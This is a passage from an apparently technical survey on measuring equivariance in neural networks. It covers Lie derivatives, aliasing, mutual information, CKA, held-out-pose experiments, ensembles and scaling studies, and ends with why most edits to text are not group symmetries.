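where the loss is the mismatch on image i, R(A) is a penalty on the matrix and λ sets its strength. The mismatch that remains on new images is the measure of equivariance. Each transformation needs its own fit.

The penalty is important because the matrix is large. For a small patch of the edge-count features from the first section, it had about a million entries, and Lenc and Vedaldi had 1,000 training images. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly and failed even for a half-turn, where the exact answer is just a permutation of the counts. Allowing only five nonzero entries in each row worked best and gave no error for the half-turn.

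They also tested whether the fitted maps were good enough for AlexNet, a convolutional network, to classify images. They flipped the images, applied the map to the features of one layer and passed the result to the remaining layers. Turning images upside down raised the error rate from 43% to 75%. A map after the first convolutional layer brought it back to 43%, and a map after the fifth brought it down to 51%. From the third layer on, maps fitted to the correct labels gave lower error rates than maps fitted to the features, although they reproduced the features less accurately. So a map can restore a network's accuracy without accurately describing how its features transform.

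According to *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026), an exact rule exists exactly when any two inputs with the same features still have the same features after the transformation. We saw earlier that equivariance requires this. The condition is also sufficient, because we can define the rule as the one that sends f(x) to f(gx). These rules combine correctly without further assumptions, since applying the rule for h and then the rule for g takes f(x) to f(hx) and then to f(ghx), which is where the rule for gh sends it.

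If a fitted map leaves a mismatch, the layer may have discarded information that the transformed features depend on, or the chosen type of map may be too simple. For example, if a layer keeps only the first of two numbers and the transformation swaps them, no map can recover the new first number. If the feature is instead u and the transformed feature is (u² − 1)/√2, u determines the transformed feature, but no linear map can compute it. Sun shows that the expected squared mismatch is the sum of the errors from these two causes, so we can't attribute it to either one without further experiments.

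Schlesinger and colleagues give a case where the fitted map is too simple. They linearly mixed the outputs of an exactly equivariant filter and appended squares of such mixtures. This lost no information, but the fitted maps left a mismatch of about 0.7, on a scale where an affine map fitted to randomly paired outputs leaves 1. A constant layer gives a perfect fit, even though it discards all information about the input.

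### Very small transformations

Some groups, such as the rotations by any angle, contain transformations as small as we like, which makes it possible to use derivatives. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, consider a family of transformations g_t that starts with doing nothing at t = 0, such as the rotations by an angle t. We transform the input by g_t, apply f and undo g_t on the output. For an equivariant function the result is f(x) whatever t is. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result starts to change:

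Lf(x) = d/dt [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

Suppose f doubles the height of a point in the plane, so f(a, b) = (a, 2b). Rotating (1, 0) by a small angle t gives approximately (1, t). The function turns this into (1, 2t), and rotating back by t gives approximately (1, t). As t increases from zero, the result moves away from f(1, 0) = (1, 0) at a rate of (0, 1), so the function is not equivariant to rotation. A function that doubles both coordinates turns (1, t) into (2, 2t), which rotates back to approximately (2, 0). This matches the function's output for (1, 0), so the Lie derivative there is zero.

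The local equivariance error, or LEE, is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs. Standard software for training neural networks can compute the derivative Lf, and nobody has to choose a size for the test rotations.

If the Lie derivative is zero for every input and every direction in which the group can move it, the function is equivariant under all transformations built from small ones. This excludes mirror reflections, which no sequence of small rotations can produce. A small average Lie derivative on a dataset also doesn't guarantee approximate equivariance under large transformations. In practice, the errors under small and large transformations seem to be related, because Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of up to ten pixels in their survey of 410 vision models, which the next section covers.

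LEE still requires an output action, and choosing the wrong one can reverse the ranking of models. Gruver and colleagues assume that rotating an image only moves its hidden features to new positions. In many networks designed for rotation, rotating the image also mixes the features at each position. Schlesinger and colleagues computed a version of LEE, normalised by the size of the features, for four models of point clouds. An exactly equivariant network had the worst score, 0.9999 (lower is meant to be better). An ordinary network trained with augmentation scored 0.37, and one trained without it scored 0.64. An untrained network had the best score, 0.25, because its features were nearly constant and so hardly changed when the input did.

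Hu, Li and Lin (2024), in *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types*, treat the actions themselves as unknowns. Let M be the matrix for the direction in which a very small transformation moves the input, and N the matrix for the output. For the continuous groups they consider, equivariance is equivalent to

N f(x) = ∇f(x) M x for every x,

where ∇f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f. Each example gives linear equations for the entries of M and N, and the solutions are symmetries of the trained network.

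Some of these solutions are of little interest. For example, if a function doubles a point's height, moving the input around a circle moves the output around an ellipse. This counts as a solution, and every invertible linear function has a similar one. Other uninteresting solutions can come from coincidences in the dataset. In a dataset of two orbiting bodies with equal masses, the positions are always opposite each other, which creates symmetries that mix the two bodies and have no physical meaning. Hu and colleagues therefore use what they know about the data to restrict the form of M and N.

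### Assigning the error to layers

Lie derivatives obey a chain rule. If a network applies h and then f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J (Lh)(x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). The first term is the error that f adds. The second is the error of h after f has enlarged or reduced it. By using this rule repeatedly, Gruver and colleagues divide a network's error into one term for each layer.

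They then compare the sizes of these terms, which may not add up to the size of the total error. If a network's two layers contribute 0.9 and −0.9, the sizes add up to 1.8, but the total error is 0. How the error is split between layers also depends on the action we assume for the hidden features. The total doesn't, because the hidden action and its inverse cancel in the derivation.

In the convolutional networks tested, much of the error in shift equivariance came from the layers that reduce resolution and from the nonlinear functions applied at each position. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which converts the image into patches. Each component's share of the error was nearly the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, even in a convolutional network, which suggests that the three kinds of error have a common cause.

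### Aliasing

Gruver and colleagues identify that cause as aliasing, which occurs when a grid has too few points to represent fine detail. For example, a layer that keeps every other number in a row turns (3, 1, 4, 1) into (3, 4). If we shift the row by one place, it becomes (1, 3, 1, 4) and the layer keeps (1, 1), which is not a shifted version of (3, 4). If we shift it by two places, it becomes (4, 1, 3, 1) and the layer keeps (4, 3), which is (3, 4) shifted by one place. So halving the resolution preserves equivariance only to shifts by an even number of places.

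We can describe the damage more exactly with waves. Suppose a wave has n cycles across the image and we keep only s samples. At those samples, it has the same values as a wave with n mod s cycles, or with (n mod s) − s cycles if n mod s is greater than s/2. With n = 3 and s = 4, this gives −1, which means the sampled wave has one cycle and moves in the opposite direction from the original. If we shift the original right by 1/24 of the image's width, the sampled wave moves left by 1/8 of the width. Gruver and colleagues prove that each frequency adds a squared error proportional to its squared strength times (apparent frequency − true frequency)². In this example, the last factor is (−1 − 3)² = 16.

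Nonlinear functions cause aliasing because they create new frequencies. Squaring a three-cycle wave gives a constant plus a six-cycle wave, but a grid of eight samples can represent at most four cycles. This error appears only when we shift the image by a fraction of a pixel.

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* includes a version of its equivariance measure for fractional shifts. When Gruver and colleagues used the measure to compare layers of different sizes, they found that the ranking depended heavily on whether they divided by the number of features or by its square root.

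### Mutual information

Schlesinger and colleagues do without the output action and, as mentioned earlier, check only whether the features of the original and transformed inputs determine each other. Let X be a random input, Y = f(X) and Y′ = f(gX). The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits it takes to specify Y, and H(Y | Y′) is the number it still takes if we already know Y′. The mutual information I = H(Y) − H(Y | Y′) is the amount that each reveals about the other. Normalized mutual information puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

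NMI = 2I / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

The proof that equivariance forces NMI to equal 1 takes two lines:

1. If f is equivariant, then Y′ = gY and Y = g⁻¹Y′, so H(Y | Y′) = H(Y′ | Y) = 0.
2. Since 2I = H(Y) + H(Y′) − H(Y | Y′) − H(Y′ | Y), it follows that 2I = H(Y) + H(Y′), and NMI = 1.

The proof assumes that the outputs vary. For a constant function both entropies are zero and NMI is undefined.

The converse fails because the rule that links the two outputs need not match the group. For example, suppose a table assigns a different random code to every possible image. Each code identifies its image, and therefore also the code of the rotated image, so NMI is 1 for every rotation even though the codes have no geometric meaning. By Sun's condition, there is a rule for the codes that combines correctly, but it is as long as the table. A score below 1 therefore rules out equivariance under any output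 action, while a score of 1 establishes only that some rule exists. If the data don't include the transformed inputs, the rules for different transformations may not combine correctly.

### Two filters and 65,536 images

A 4×4 grid can be coloured in black and white in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, few enough for Schlesinger and colleagues to compare two filters by running every grid through each and counting the outputs exactly. The Laplacian filter measures how each pixel differs from its neighbours in all directions, while the Sobel-X filter measures how brightness changes from left to right. They reduced each output value to one of two levels and added up the results in each quarter of the image. A 90° rotation permutes the quarters, so adding up by quarter preserves the symmetry.

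| Rotation | Laplacian NMI | Sobel-X NMI |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.000 | 0.195 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 1.000 | 0.195 |

The Laplacian has no preferred direction, so it passes the test for every rotation. After the image makes a quarter-turn, the Sobel-X filter measures changes that were vertical in the original image, and its original output contains little information about those. After a half-turn, it measures the same changes with left and right swapped, so its output rotates with the image and changes sign. Each output can still be computed from the other, so NMI is 1.

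A direct comparison that allows only for the rotation would miss equivariance with a sign flip. If f(gx) = −g f(x), the squared mismatch is ‖2 f(gx)‖², and dividing by ‖f(gx)‖² gives 4. Two unrelated outputs of the same length, with an average dot product of zero, would score only about 2.

The test would have been meaningless without adding up the values in each quarter. To estimate how much mutual information arises by chance, Schlesinger and colleagues randomly re-paired the original and transformed outputs. With totals for each quarter, the Laplacian had 486 different outputs, and the random pairs shared 0.8 bits, compared with 7.3 for the true pairs. With the full 16-bit outputs, it had 45,707 different outputs, and the random pairs shared 14.4 bits. If every output occurs only once, any pairing matches them one to one, so a random pairing scores as well as the true one. Hidden features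 are long lists of continuous values that almost never repeat, so NMI is useless for them without drastic rounding.

### Centered kernel alignment

For larger networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the similarities between examples. In its simplest form, we take n inputs, compute their features, and make an n × n table K of the dot products between all pairs. We make a second table K′ for the transformed inputs and centre both, so that each row and column averages zero. Then

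CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 if the two tables are the same up to a positive factor.

If the layer is equivariant and its output action is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, the dot products stay the same and CKA is 1. A lower score rules out equivariance under any orthogonal action. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which proposed CKA for comparing networks, argues that a similarity measure should ignore orthogonal maps but not all invertible linear maps, partly because such a measure remains well defined when there are more features than examples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that batch normalisation, a common network operation, applies an invertible linear map that changes the network's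 behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether a similarity measure should ignore such maps.

For rotations and finite groups, a change of coordinates can make any linear action on hidden features orthogonal. The action may not be orthogonal in the trained network's own coordinates, but Schlesinger and colleagues assume that it approximately is.

Relabelling the outputs can lower CKA without losing any information. Suppose four inputs have outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the transformation reverses them to 4, 3, 2 and 1. CKA is 1, because a reversal preserves distances. If we then relabel 2 as 4, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 in both lists, the outputs are 1, 4, 2 and 3 before the transformation and 3, 2, 4 and 1 after it. Each list still determines the other, so NMI is 1, but CKA falls to 0.36. When Schlesinger and colleagues scrambled the labels of the Laplacian's outputs in this way, CKA fell to near the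 level of random pairs. A low CKA may therefore mean only that the features transform by a complicated rule.

A high CKA score can also hide equivariance errors. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated images by 114.6 degrees and passed them through a network designed to be equivariant. The relative mismatch was 0.134, because a rotation by that angle does not line up with the pixel grid. Keeping only some of the output positions raised the mismatch to 0.217 through aliasing, and blurring before this step reduced it to 0.153. CKA was about 0.999 in all three cases, compared with 0.07 or less for random pairs. Aliasing changes every feature slightly but leaves the similarities between examples almost intact, so CKA is a poor way to find the errors that Gruver and colleagues trace to individual layers.

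### Separating invariance from equivariance

CKA is 1 both for an invariant layer and for a layer whose features rotate with the image, so it can't distinguish invariance from equivariance. Lin and colleagues compute a separate score for each. They look for pairs of spatial patterns, one in the original features and one in the transformed features, whose strengths are as correlated as possible. The equivariance score is the average correlation within the pairs. The invariance score also requires the two patterns in each pair to be the same. When Lin and colleagues shifted, scaled or rotated the features themselves, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 and the invariance score dropped sharply. Schlesinger and colleagues found that the equivariance score also drops for exactly equivariant networks in which a rotation mixes the features at each position.

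Domina and colleagues instead split a feature into parts that respond to the group in different ways. A single mirror reflection gives two parts, one that stays the same and one that changes sign. If a feature is 13 for an image and 9 for its reflection, the unchanging part is 11 and the other part is 2 for the image and -2 for its reflection. The feature's mean square is 125, of which 121 comes from the unchanging part, so the feature is 97% invariant. Any feature can be split this way, even in an untrained network, so the percentages describe a layer but don't test whether it is equivariant.

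### Choosing a measure

If we know the output action, the direct error is the easiest measure to interpret, and we can compare it with the model's total error. The other measures are for cases where we don't know the action or want to find which layer is responsible for the error.

| Measure | Output action | Transformations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct equivariance error | Known | Discrete or continuous | Nearly constant outputs score well on invariance |
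| Fitted map | Unknown, but of a chosen type | Discrete or continuous, one fit for each | Confuses lost information with too simple a map |
| Local equivariance error | Known, or assumed for hidden layers | Continuous only | A wrong assumption can reverse the ranking |
| Solving for the actions | Unknown, but linear | Continuous only | Finds symmetries with no useful meaning |
| Normalized mutual information | Unknown | Discrete or continuous, but outputs must be discrete | Any one-to-one function scores 1 |
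| Centered kernel alignment | Unknown, but orthogonal | Discrete or continuous, one at a time | Low after harmless relabelling, high despite aliasing |

Swapping two names in a text is a discrete change, so the two methods based on derivatives do not apply. We know how the swap should change the next-token probabilities, so a direct comparison is enough for them. We do not know how it should change the model's hidden features, so for those we would have to fit a map or use CKA.

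## How image networks acquire symmetries from data

Equivariance tests work best on images, because rotations and shifts form groups and we usually know how they should change the answer. In the largest survey, from 2022, Gruver and colleagues computed the local equivariance error of 410 trained image classifiers. Some were convolutional networks, whose design favours equivariance to shifts. The others were mostly vision transformers and mixers, which divide an image into patches and lack that design. The models also differed in size, training data and training method.

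### The survey of 410 classifiers

More accurate classifiers were more equivariant to shifts, but convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than other classifiers of equal accuracy. The same was true for rotation and shear. Gruver and colleagues argue that convolutional networks lose much of their theoretical advantage when an image moves by a fraction of a pixel, because all the classifiers share components that cause aliasing.

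They also compared ways of reducing the error. Blurring the features before each drop in resolution suppresses aliasing, and it made a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, more equivariant. Larger models, more training data and better training methods improved equivariance at least as much without changing the network's design. One of these training methods relied on blending or splicing pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

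We can't tell from the survey whether equivariance made the models accurate. Model size, training data and augmentation may improve both equivariance and accuracy, and the survey's comparison of 410 models was not a controlled experiment.

In a separate test, a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of images was trained further on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's group-equivariant network and 0.68% for the best network with built-in rotational symmetry. A network without built-in rotational symmetry could therefore compete with specialised designs. But its training digits covered all angles in every class, so the test did not require it to handle unfamiliar rotations.

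The classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images of tissue and retinas. This gap was about the same size for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

### Invariant outputs without equivariant layers

A survey of outputs does not show how a network becomes invariant. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, measured several stages of the same network with a quantity they call the G-empirical equivariance deviation:

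G-EED = average of m(f(gx), g f̂(x)),

where m is any chosen distance and the average runs over the data and the group. The function f̂(x) is the average of f(gx) over those transformations that should leave the output alone. If only the identity should, this is a direct equivariance error, and if every transformation should, it measures the spread around the group average, as in the previous section.

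Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in equivariance to 45-degree rotations on randomly rotated digits. All twenty were more than 98% accurate. The researchers also checked whether each channel (the map of responses produced by one filter) in the hidden layers rotated with the image. The ordinary networks did much worse on this test than the equivariant ones, and after a small improvement at the start, further training didn't help.

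Yet the ordinary networks did become more invariant during training, both in the last hidden layer and in the output probabilities. Augmentation had produced invariance, but apparently not through a series of equivariant layers. This is possible because a final layer can give the same label to hidden features that have no simple geometric relation to each other. In the last hidden layer, the networks with built-in symmetry were more invariant than the ordinary ones by Euclidean distance, but less invariant by cosine similarity, which ignores the magnitude of the feature vector.

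The hidden-layer measure assumed that rotating the input rotates each channel separately, but rotation moves the activity of the curve detectors described earlier from one channel to another. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) allow for this in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* They rotate the input, take one channel of the resulting features, and find the channel of the original features that matches it best once rotated. The score is the correlation between the two.

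With this measure, they did find learned rotation equivariance in early and middle layers. They trained small convolutional networks on six digit classes, using upright digits, randomly rotated digits with unchanged labels, or rotated digits whose labels also gave the rotation. In all three cases, the early and middle layers contained rotated copies of the same features to about the same extent, and only the late layers differed. A network evidently learns some rotated filters even from upright digits, perhaps because their strokes already run in many directions. So in both studies, adding rotations to the task mainly changed the end of the network.

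By contrast, training on randomly cropped images increased shift equivariance from the middle layers onwards, while mirror flips had no clear effect. When Bruintjes and colleagues made a network two, four or eight times as wide, its intermediate features became less equivariant, although its final features were equally invariant. They suggest that a narrow network benefits from a compact representation and therefore reuses features. The drop in equivariance is more convincing because choosing the best match among many channels should favour wide networks by chance.

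These findings qualify the 2022 survey. Bruintjes and colleagues tested six large classifiers and found that the convolutional networks were more equivariant in their intermediate layers than the vision transformer and the mixer. But the vision transformer had the highest rotation equivariance of all six after the last pooling step, so equivariance at the output is a poor guide to equivariance in earlier layers. Shift equivariance at the output was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy, but six models are too few to support firm conclusions.

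Higher accuracy can also come with less invariance. Kvinge and colleagues trained networks to recognise ships and other maritime objects in overhead images, where an object's orientation doesn't affect its category. Networks first trained on ordinary photographs tended to be slightly more accurate than networks trained from scratch, but their features were less invariant to rotation. Ordinary photographs contain few upside-down dogs or vehicles, so the earlier training rarely required the networks to ignore orientation.

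### The held-out pose

In most of these experiments, every class appeared in training at every angle used in the test. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, left out one combination of class and angle, such as upright fives. They made eight copies of each handwritten digit, rotated in steps of 45 degrees. The network trained on the other nine digits at all eight angles and on fives at the remaining seven, then had to classify upright fives.

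A network that had learned from the other nine digits that rotation preserves identity should recognise the incomplete digit in its missing pose. Perin and Deny trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class. All three did almost as well on new examples of familiar combinations of digit and pose as on the training data, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, did not help, so there was no sign of grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples.

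With enough closely spaced rotations of each digit, all three types of network did recognise the missing pose. They improved gradually, as we would expect if they were interpolating between similar pictures.

### A kernel account of the failure

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x from its similarity to the training inputs:

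f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the weights αᵢ are set so that the predictions match the training labels. Under a common scaling of the initial weights, training an infinitely wide network amounts to kernel regression with a kernel that depends only on the architecture, called the neural tangent kernel.

Consider two digits, each pictured at N angles, with one digit labeled +1 and the other −1. We list the 2N pictures so that the digits alternate, and put the similarity of each pair in a matrix K. If similarity depends only on how many places apart two pictures are in the list, wrapping around from the end to the beginning, then K is circulant, like the matrices of the shift-equivariant layers in the first section.

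Now we leave out picture i and predict its label from the others. A standard result for kernel regression gives the error as entry i of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, where y is the list of labels. Because the labels alternate, y is an eigenvector of K, meaning that K only multiplies it by a number, λ_alt. The numerator is therefore 1/λ_alt, up to sign. All diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are equal to the average of 1/λ over the eigenvalues of K, so

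error = (1/λ_alt) / average(1/λ).

The prediction has the right sign if the error is below 1.

The smallest case has two digits, each upright and upside down. Every picture has similarity 1 to itself, b to the same digit in the other pose, and a to each picture of the other digit. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and λ_alt = 1 − 2a + b. If we leave out one picture whose label is +1, the formula gives these predictions:

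| Situation | a | b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a digit changes it more than replacing it with the other digit | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.51 |
| The two digits look very different | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.54 |
| The kernel is invariant to the turn | 0.1 | 1 | +1 |

In the first row, the prediction is wrong even though the training data include the other digit in both poses with the same label. Those two pictures affect the prediction only through their similarity to other pictures. The formula has no way to extend the invariance of one digit to the other. In the last row, 1 − b is zero, so the average of 1/λ is infinite and the error disappears.

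This also explains why closely spaced angles help. Two copies of a digit that differ by a few degrees look nearly identical, so the kernel can interpolate between the neighbours of the missing pose. For fully connected networks, Perin and Deny found that 1/λ_alt falls as the average images of the two digits move apart, and that the average of 1/λ grows as the rotated copies of each digit get closer together.

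Real digits do not alternate evenly, so the researchers averaged the similarity table to make it circulant. The formula still predicted the errors well for pairs of digits, and it roughly matched trained networks of ordinary width. When they extended the formula to all ten classes, with 13 examples of each, the predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as a trained network's accuracy did.

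A convolutional network with an ordinary fully connected last layer was not guaranteed to generalize to a missing position, even though its convolutions are equivariant to shifts. When the last step instead averaged each channel over the whole image, the network became invariant to shifts and its error on a missing position was zero. This averaging network also had surprisingly low errors on missing rotations. The theory does not fully explain why, but Perin and Deny speculate that rotated copies share local patterns that the network can use.

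Perin and Deny's conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry is broader than their evidence. In their theory, the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are to the network, stays fixed during training, whereas practical networks can change it by learning new features. They acknowledge that other datasets, architectures or initial weights might give a different result. They also trained their networks from scratch on small pictures of digits. For larger models, they cite a 2025 study by Ollikka and colleagues in which people recognised objects in unusual poses better than leading image networks and most vision-language models.

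### Ensembles that become equivariant

In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) use the same kernel theory to prove a positive result about ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks trained from different random starting weights. An ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if the training set contains every transformed copy of every example. This holds at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set.

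The proof for an invariant task uses the fact that rotating both inputs leaves their similarity unchanged in a fully connected network. Therefore

f(gx) = Σ αᵢ k(gx, xᵢ) = Σ αᵢ k(x, g⁻¹xᵢ).

The training set contains every rotation of every picture, so applying g⁻¹ to it only reorders the pictures. Rotated copies of a picture have the same label and receive the same weight αᵢ, so the sum is still f(x).

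The theorem is consistent with the held-out-pose experiment because it requires complete orbits for every class. If the upright fives are missing, a rotation turns some of the training fives into pictures outside the training set, and the last step of the proof fails. The theorem therefore can't be used to infer a missing pose.

Nor does it promise correct answers. Before training, the ensemble's average output is zero for every input, which is already perfectly equivariant.

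Gerken and Kessel tested the prediction on a physical model of 25 interacting magnetic spins in a square grid, whose energy stays the same when the grid is rotated by 90 degrees. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of single networks varied across rotations by 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks. They also trained networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits at 16 angles. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same prediction as for the unrotated digit at an average of 15.2 of the 16 angles, compared with 12.8 for single networks. A network with built-in symmetry averaged 15.1 rather than 16 because rotating pixels by such angles introduces small errors.

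*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* relies on infinite width, but *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes this condition and allows random augmentation. The result still requires that the starting weights be as likely as their transformed versions, which is true of the usual random values, and that transforming a permitted filter give another permitted filter. Under these conditions, each possible trained network is as likely as a counterpart that makes the matching errors on rotated inputs, so averaging over all networks cancels the asymmetric parts.

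Only the average of the networks is equivariant. As with group averaging, this is poor evidence that any single network has learned the symmetry.

Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) show in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* that augmentation gives a weaker guarantee for a single network. If the weights of each layer are exactly equivariant, training on fully augmented data keeps them so, but a small departure from equivariance may grow. They prove that a strong enough penalty on the non-equivariant part of the weights makes such a departure shrink towards zero. In their experiment with quarter-turns of digits, a moderate penalty kept the augmented networks close to equivariance, while networks without augmentation drifted away. Calculating the penalty requires knowing the symmetry in advance, so this method does not discover new symmetries.

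### Building symmetry in or learning it at scale

Augmentation gives weaker guarantees than building the symmetry in, but it is sometimes preferred, partly because equivariant networks can be complicated and slow. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry in its design, and AlphaFold 3 replaced this with augmentation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several later systems for molecules and materials that did the same. They are all based on transformers, and their tasks involve only a few kinds of symmetry, including angle-preserving ones, which transformers learn efficiently. With large datasets, augmentation gave similar performance with less computation.

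Controlled comparisons are less favourable to augmentation. For example, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), the Geometric Algebra Transformer study mentioned in the first section, compared networks on predicting how rigid bodies interact. The equivariant networks outperformed ordinary ones at every compute budget, and the best way to divide a budget between model size and length of training differed between the two types.

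Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, examined how the gap changes with scale. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. For each kind, the error fell with the amount of compute C roughly as

error = F × C^(−γ),

with constants F and γ. If two designs differ only in F, their errors keep the same ratio at every scale. If they differ in γ, the ratio changes. With exponents of 0.1 and 0.2, for example, a thousand times more compute halves one error and quarters the other.

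The measured exponents were larger for designs with more detailed rotational symmetry, so the advantage of equivariance grew with scale. This was true whether Ngo and Ravanbakhsh counted arithmetic operations or hours of computing time. The comparison by time matters because equivariant networks use the hardware less efficiently. Adding a training loss on randomly rotated examples did not give the ordinary network the same benefit. Averaging its predictions over rotated inputs lowered F but left γ unchanged.

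These results are good evidence against the idea that scale always makes built-in symmetry unnecessary, but they do not directly test systems like AlphaFold 3. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable on this task, so they used an unconstrained network that passes messages between neighbouring atoms. Their largest models also had to fit on a single graphics processor. AlphaFold 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in much more than symmetry, so its success does not show what effect dropping built-in symmetry had. Augmentation may be the better choice when a simple transformer is good enough and needs little compute, while precise force predictions seem to gain more from built-in symmetry.

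### A rule or a covered orbit

A network that is accurate on an entire orbit may be applying a rule that relates each input to its transformed versions, or it may have seen enough examples along the orbit to interpolate between them. We can distinguish the two by removing part of an orbit from the training data. A rule would let the network handle the missing part however large the gap is, whereas interpolation should get worse as the gap widens.

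Networks with built-in equivariance show how a model that follows the symmetry rule performs in such a test. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained small networks on a limited range of orientations to predict how a scene changes after an action. The equivariant networks had the same error at unseen orientations as at familiar ones. For ordinary networks without augmentation, the error rose about 13-fold in two dimensions and 17-fold in three. When the ordinary networks trained on all orientations, their worst error was only 1.06 to 1.46 times their error on the original range. The equivariant network's error was equal across orientations but not especially low. In three dimensions, its squared error was 43% of the squared error from predicting no change.

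The networks in the held-out-pose experiment behaved more like interpolators, since they needed closely spaced angles even after seeing nine other digits in every pose. But learned invariance can extend somewhat beyond the training examples. Kvinge and colleagues found that, on other kinds of images, networks trained on rotated digits also had more rotation-invariant features than untrained networks. The angles were the same as in training, so this shows transfer to new objects, not to new rotations.

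If training covered the same angles for every class, high accuracy on randomly rotated test images is compatible with both explanations, as is the fine-tuned transformer's 1.14% error. To distinguish them, we would have to withhold some angles for some classes during training and measure how accuracy changes with the size of the withheld range.

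## Why most changes to text are not symmetries

Rotations and shifts of images form groups, but most edits to a text do not. Some edits have no inverse, and others change the meaning when combined. Even edits that form a group may be valid only in some contexts, in which case they are not symmetries of the task.

### Synonyms, paraphrases, reorderings and translations

An edit that replaces "big" with "large" everywhere has no inverse, because "a big dog" and "a large dog" both end up as "a large dog". Exchanging the two words does have an inverse and gives a group, like the swap of "Anna" and "Ben" earlier, but this group is not a symmetry of English. It turns "my big sister" into "my large sister" and "a thief at large" into "a thief at big". We could limit the exchange to phrases where both words fit and mean the same, but we would then need a complete list of those phrases.

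Small changes in meaning also add up when we substitute one near-synonym after another. "A bright student" can become "a clever student", then "a cunning student", then "a sly student". Each substitution changes the meaning only a little, but the last phrase is close to an insult. In a group, any sequence of allowed changes is itself an allowed change, so a group that contains these small changes must also contain the large ones they add up to.

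A sentence has many paraphrases, so paraphrasing is a function only once we fix a procedure for choosing one. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models as the procedure. They had a model paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts began to alternate between two forms, so that each text was similar to the one two rounds earlier. For GPT-4o, texts two rounds apart had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical. Switching between models or prompts did not break the cycle. One original sentence described a Senate rule that would "prevent 51 senators from steamrolling the opposition". After eight rounds, the rule would "stop a simple majority of 51 senators from overpowering the minority".

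The researchers call paraphrasing invertible because a text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. But this only means the relation holds in both directions, which is weaker than having an inverse. In their measurements, the original text was hard to predict from its first paraphrase, while later texts were easy to predict from their successors. When a sequence enters an exact cycle from outside, one text in the cycle has two predecessors, one inside the cycle and one outside, so no function can undo that step.

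Even a purely grammatical paraphrase can change a sentence's meaning. Turning an active sentence into a passive one usually preserves the meaning, but not always. "Everyone here speaks two languages" allows each person to speak a different pair, whereas "Two languages are spoken by everyone here" suggests that everyone speaks the same two.

Reordering is different, because the permutations of a text's sentences do form a group. But only some of them preserve the meaning, and those may not form a group. Consider "Boil the water. Add the pasta. Set the table." Moving the last sentence to the front is harmless, since we can set the table first. Repeating the move gives "Add the pasta. Set the table. Boil the water", which is wrong because the pasta goes in before the water boils.

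Translation maps texts in one language to texts in another, so only a round trip, such as French to English and back, could be a transformation of texts in a single language. Round trips lose information. English uses "you" for both the familiar "tu" and the polite "vous", so "Tu as raison" and "Vous avez raison" both become "You are right", and a translator going back to French has to guess which one the original used.

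We can still check whether a model gives matching answers before and after such edits. But if the answers don't match, the model may still be right, because the edit may have changed the correct answer.

### Changes that do qualify

Some changes to text meet all the requirements, under conditions that we can state.

| Change | What should happen to the answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging bound variables, such as x and y in "for every x there is a y greater than x" | Nothing, unless it mentions the variables | We exchange every occurrence |
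| Exchanging made-up names, such as "zorp" and "flim" | The names change places | The names carry no other information |
| Reordering independent premises | Nothing | No premise refers to the position of another |
| Turning or reflecting a Sudoku board | It turns or reflects with the board | The rules treat rows and columns alike |
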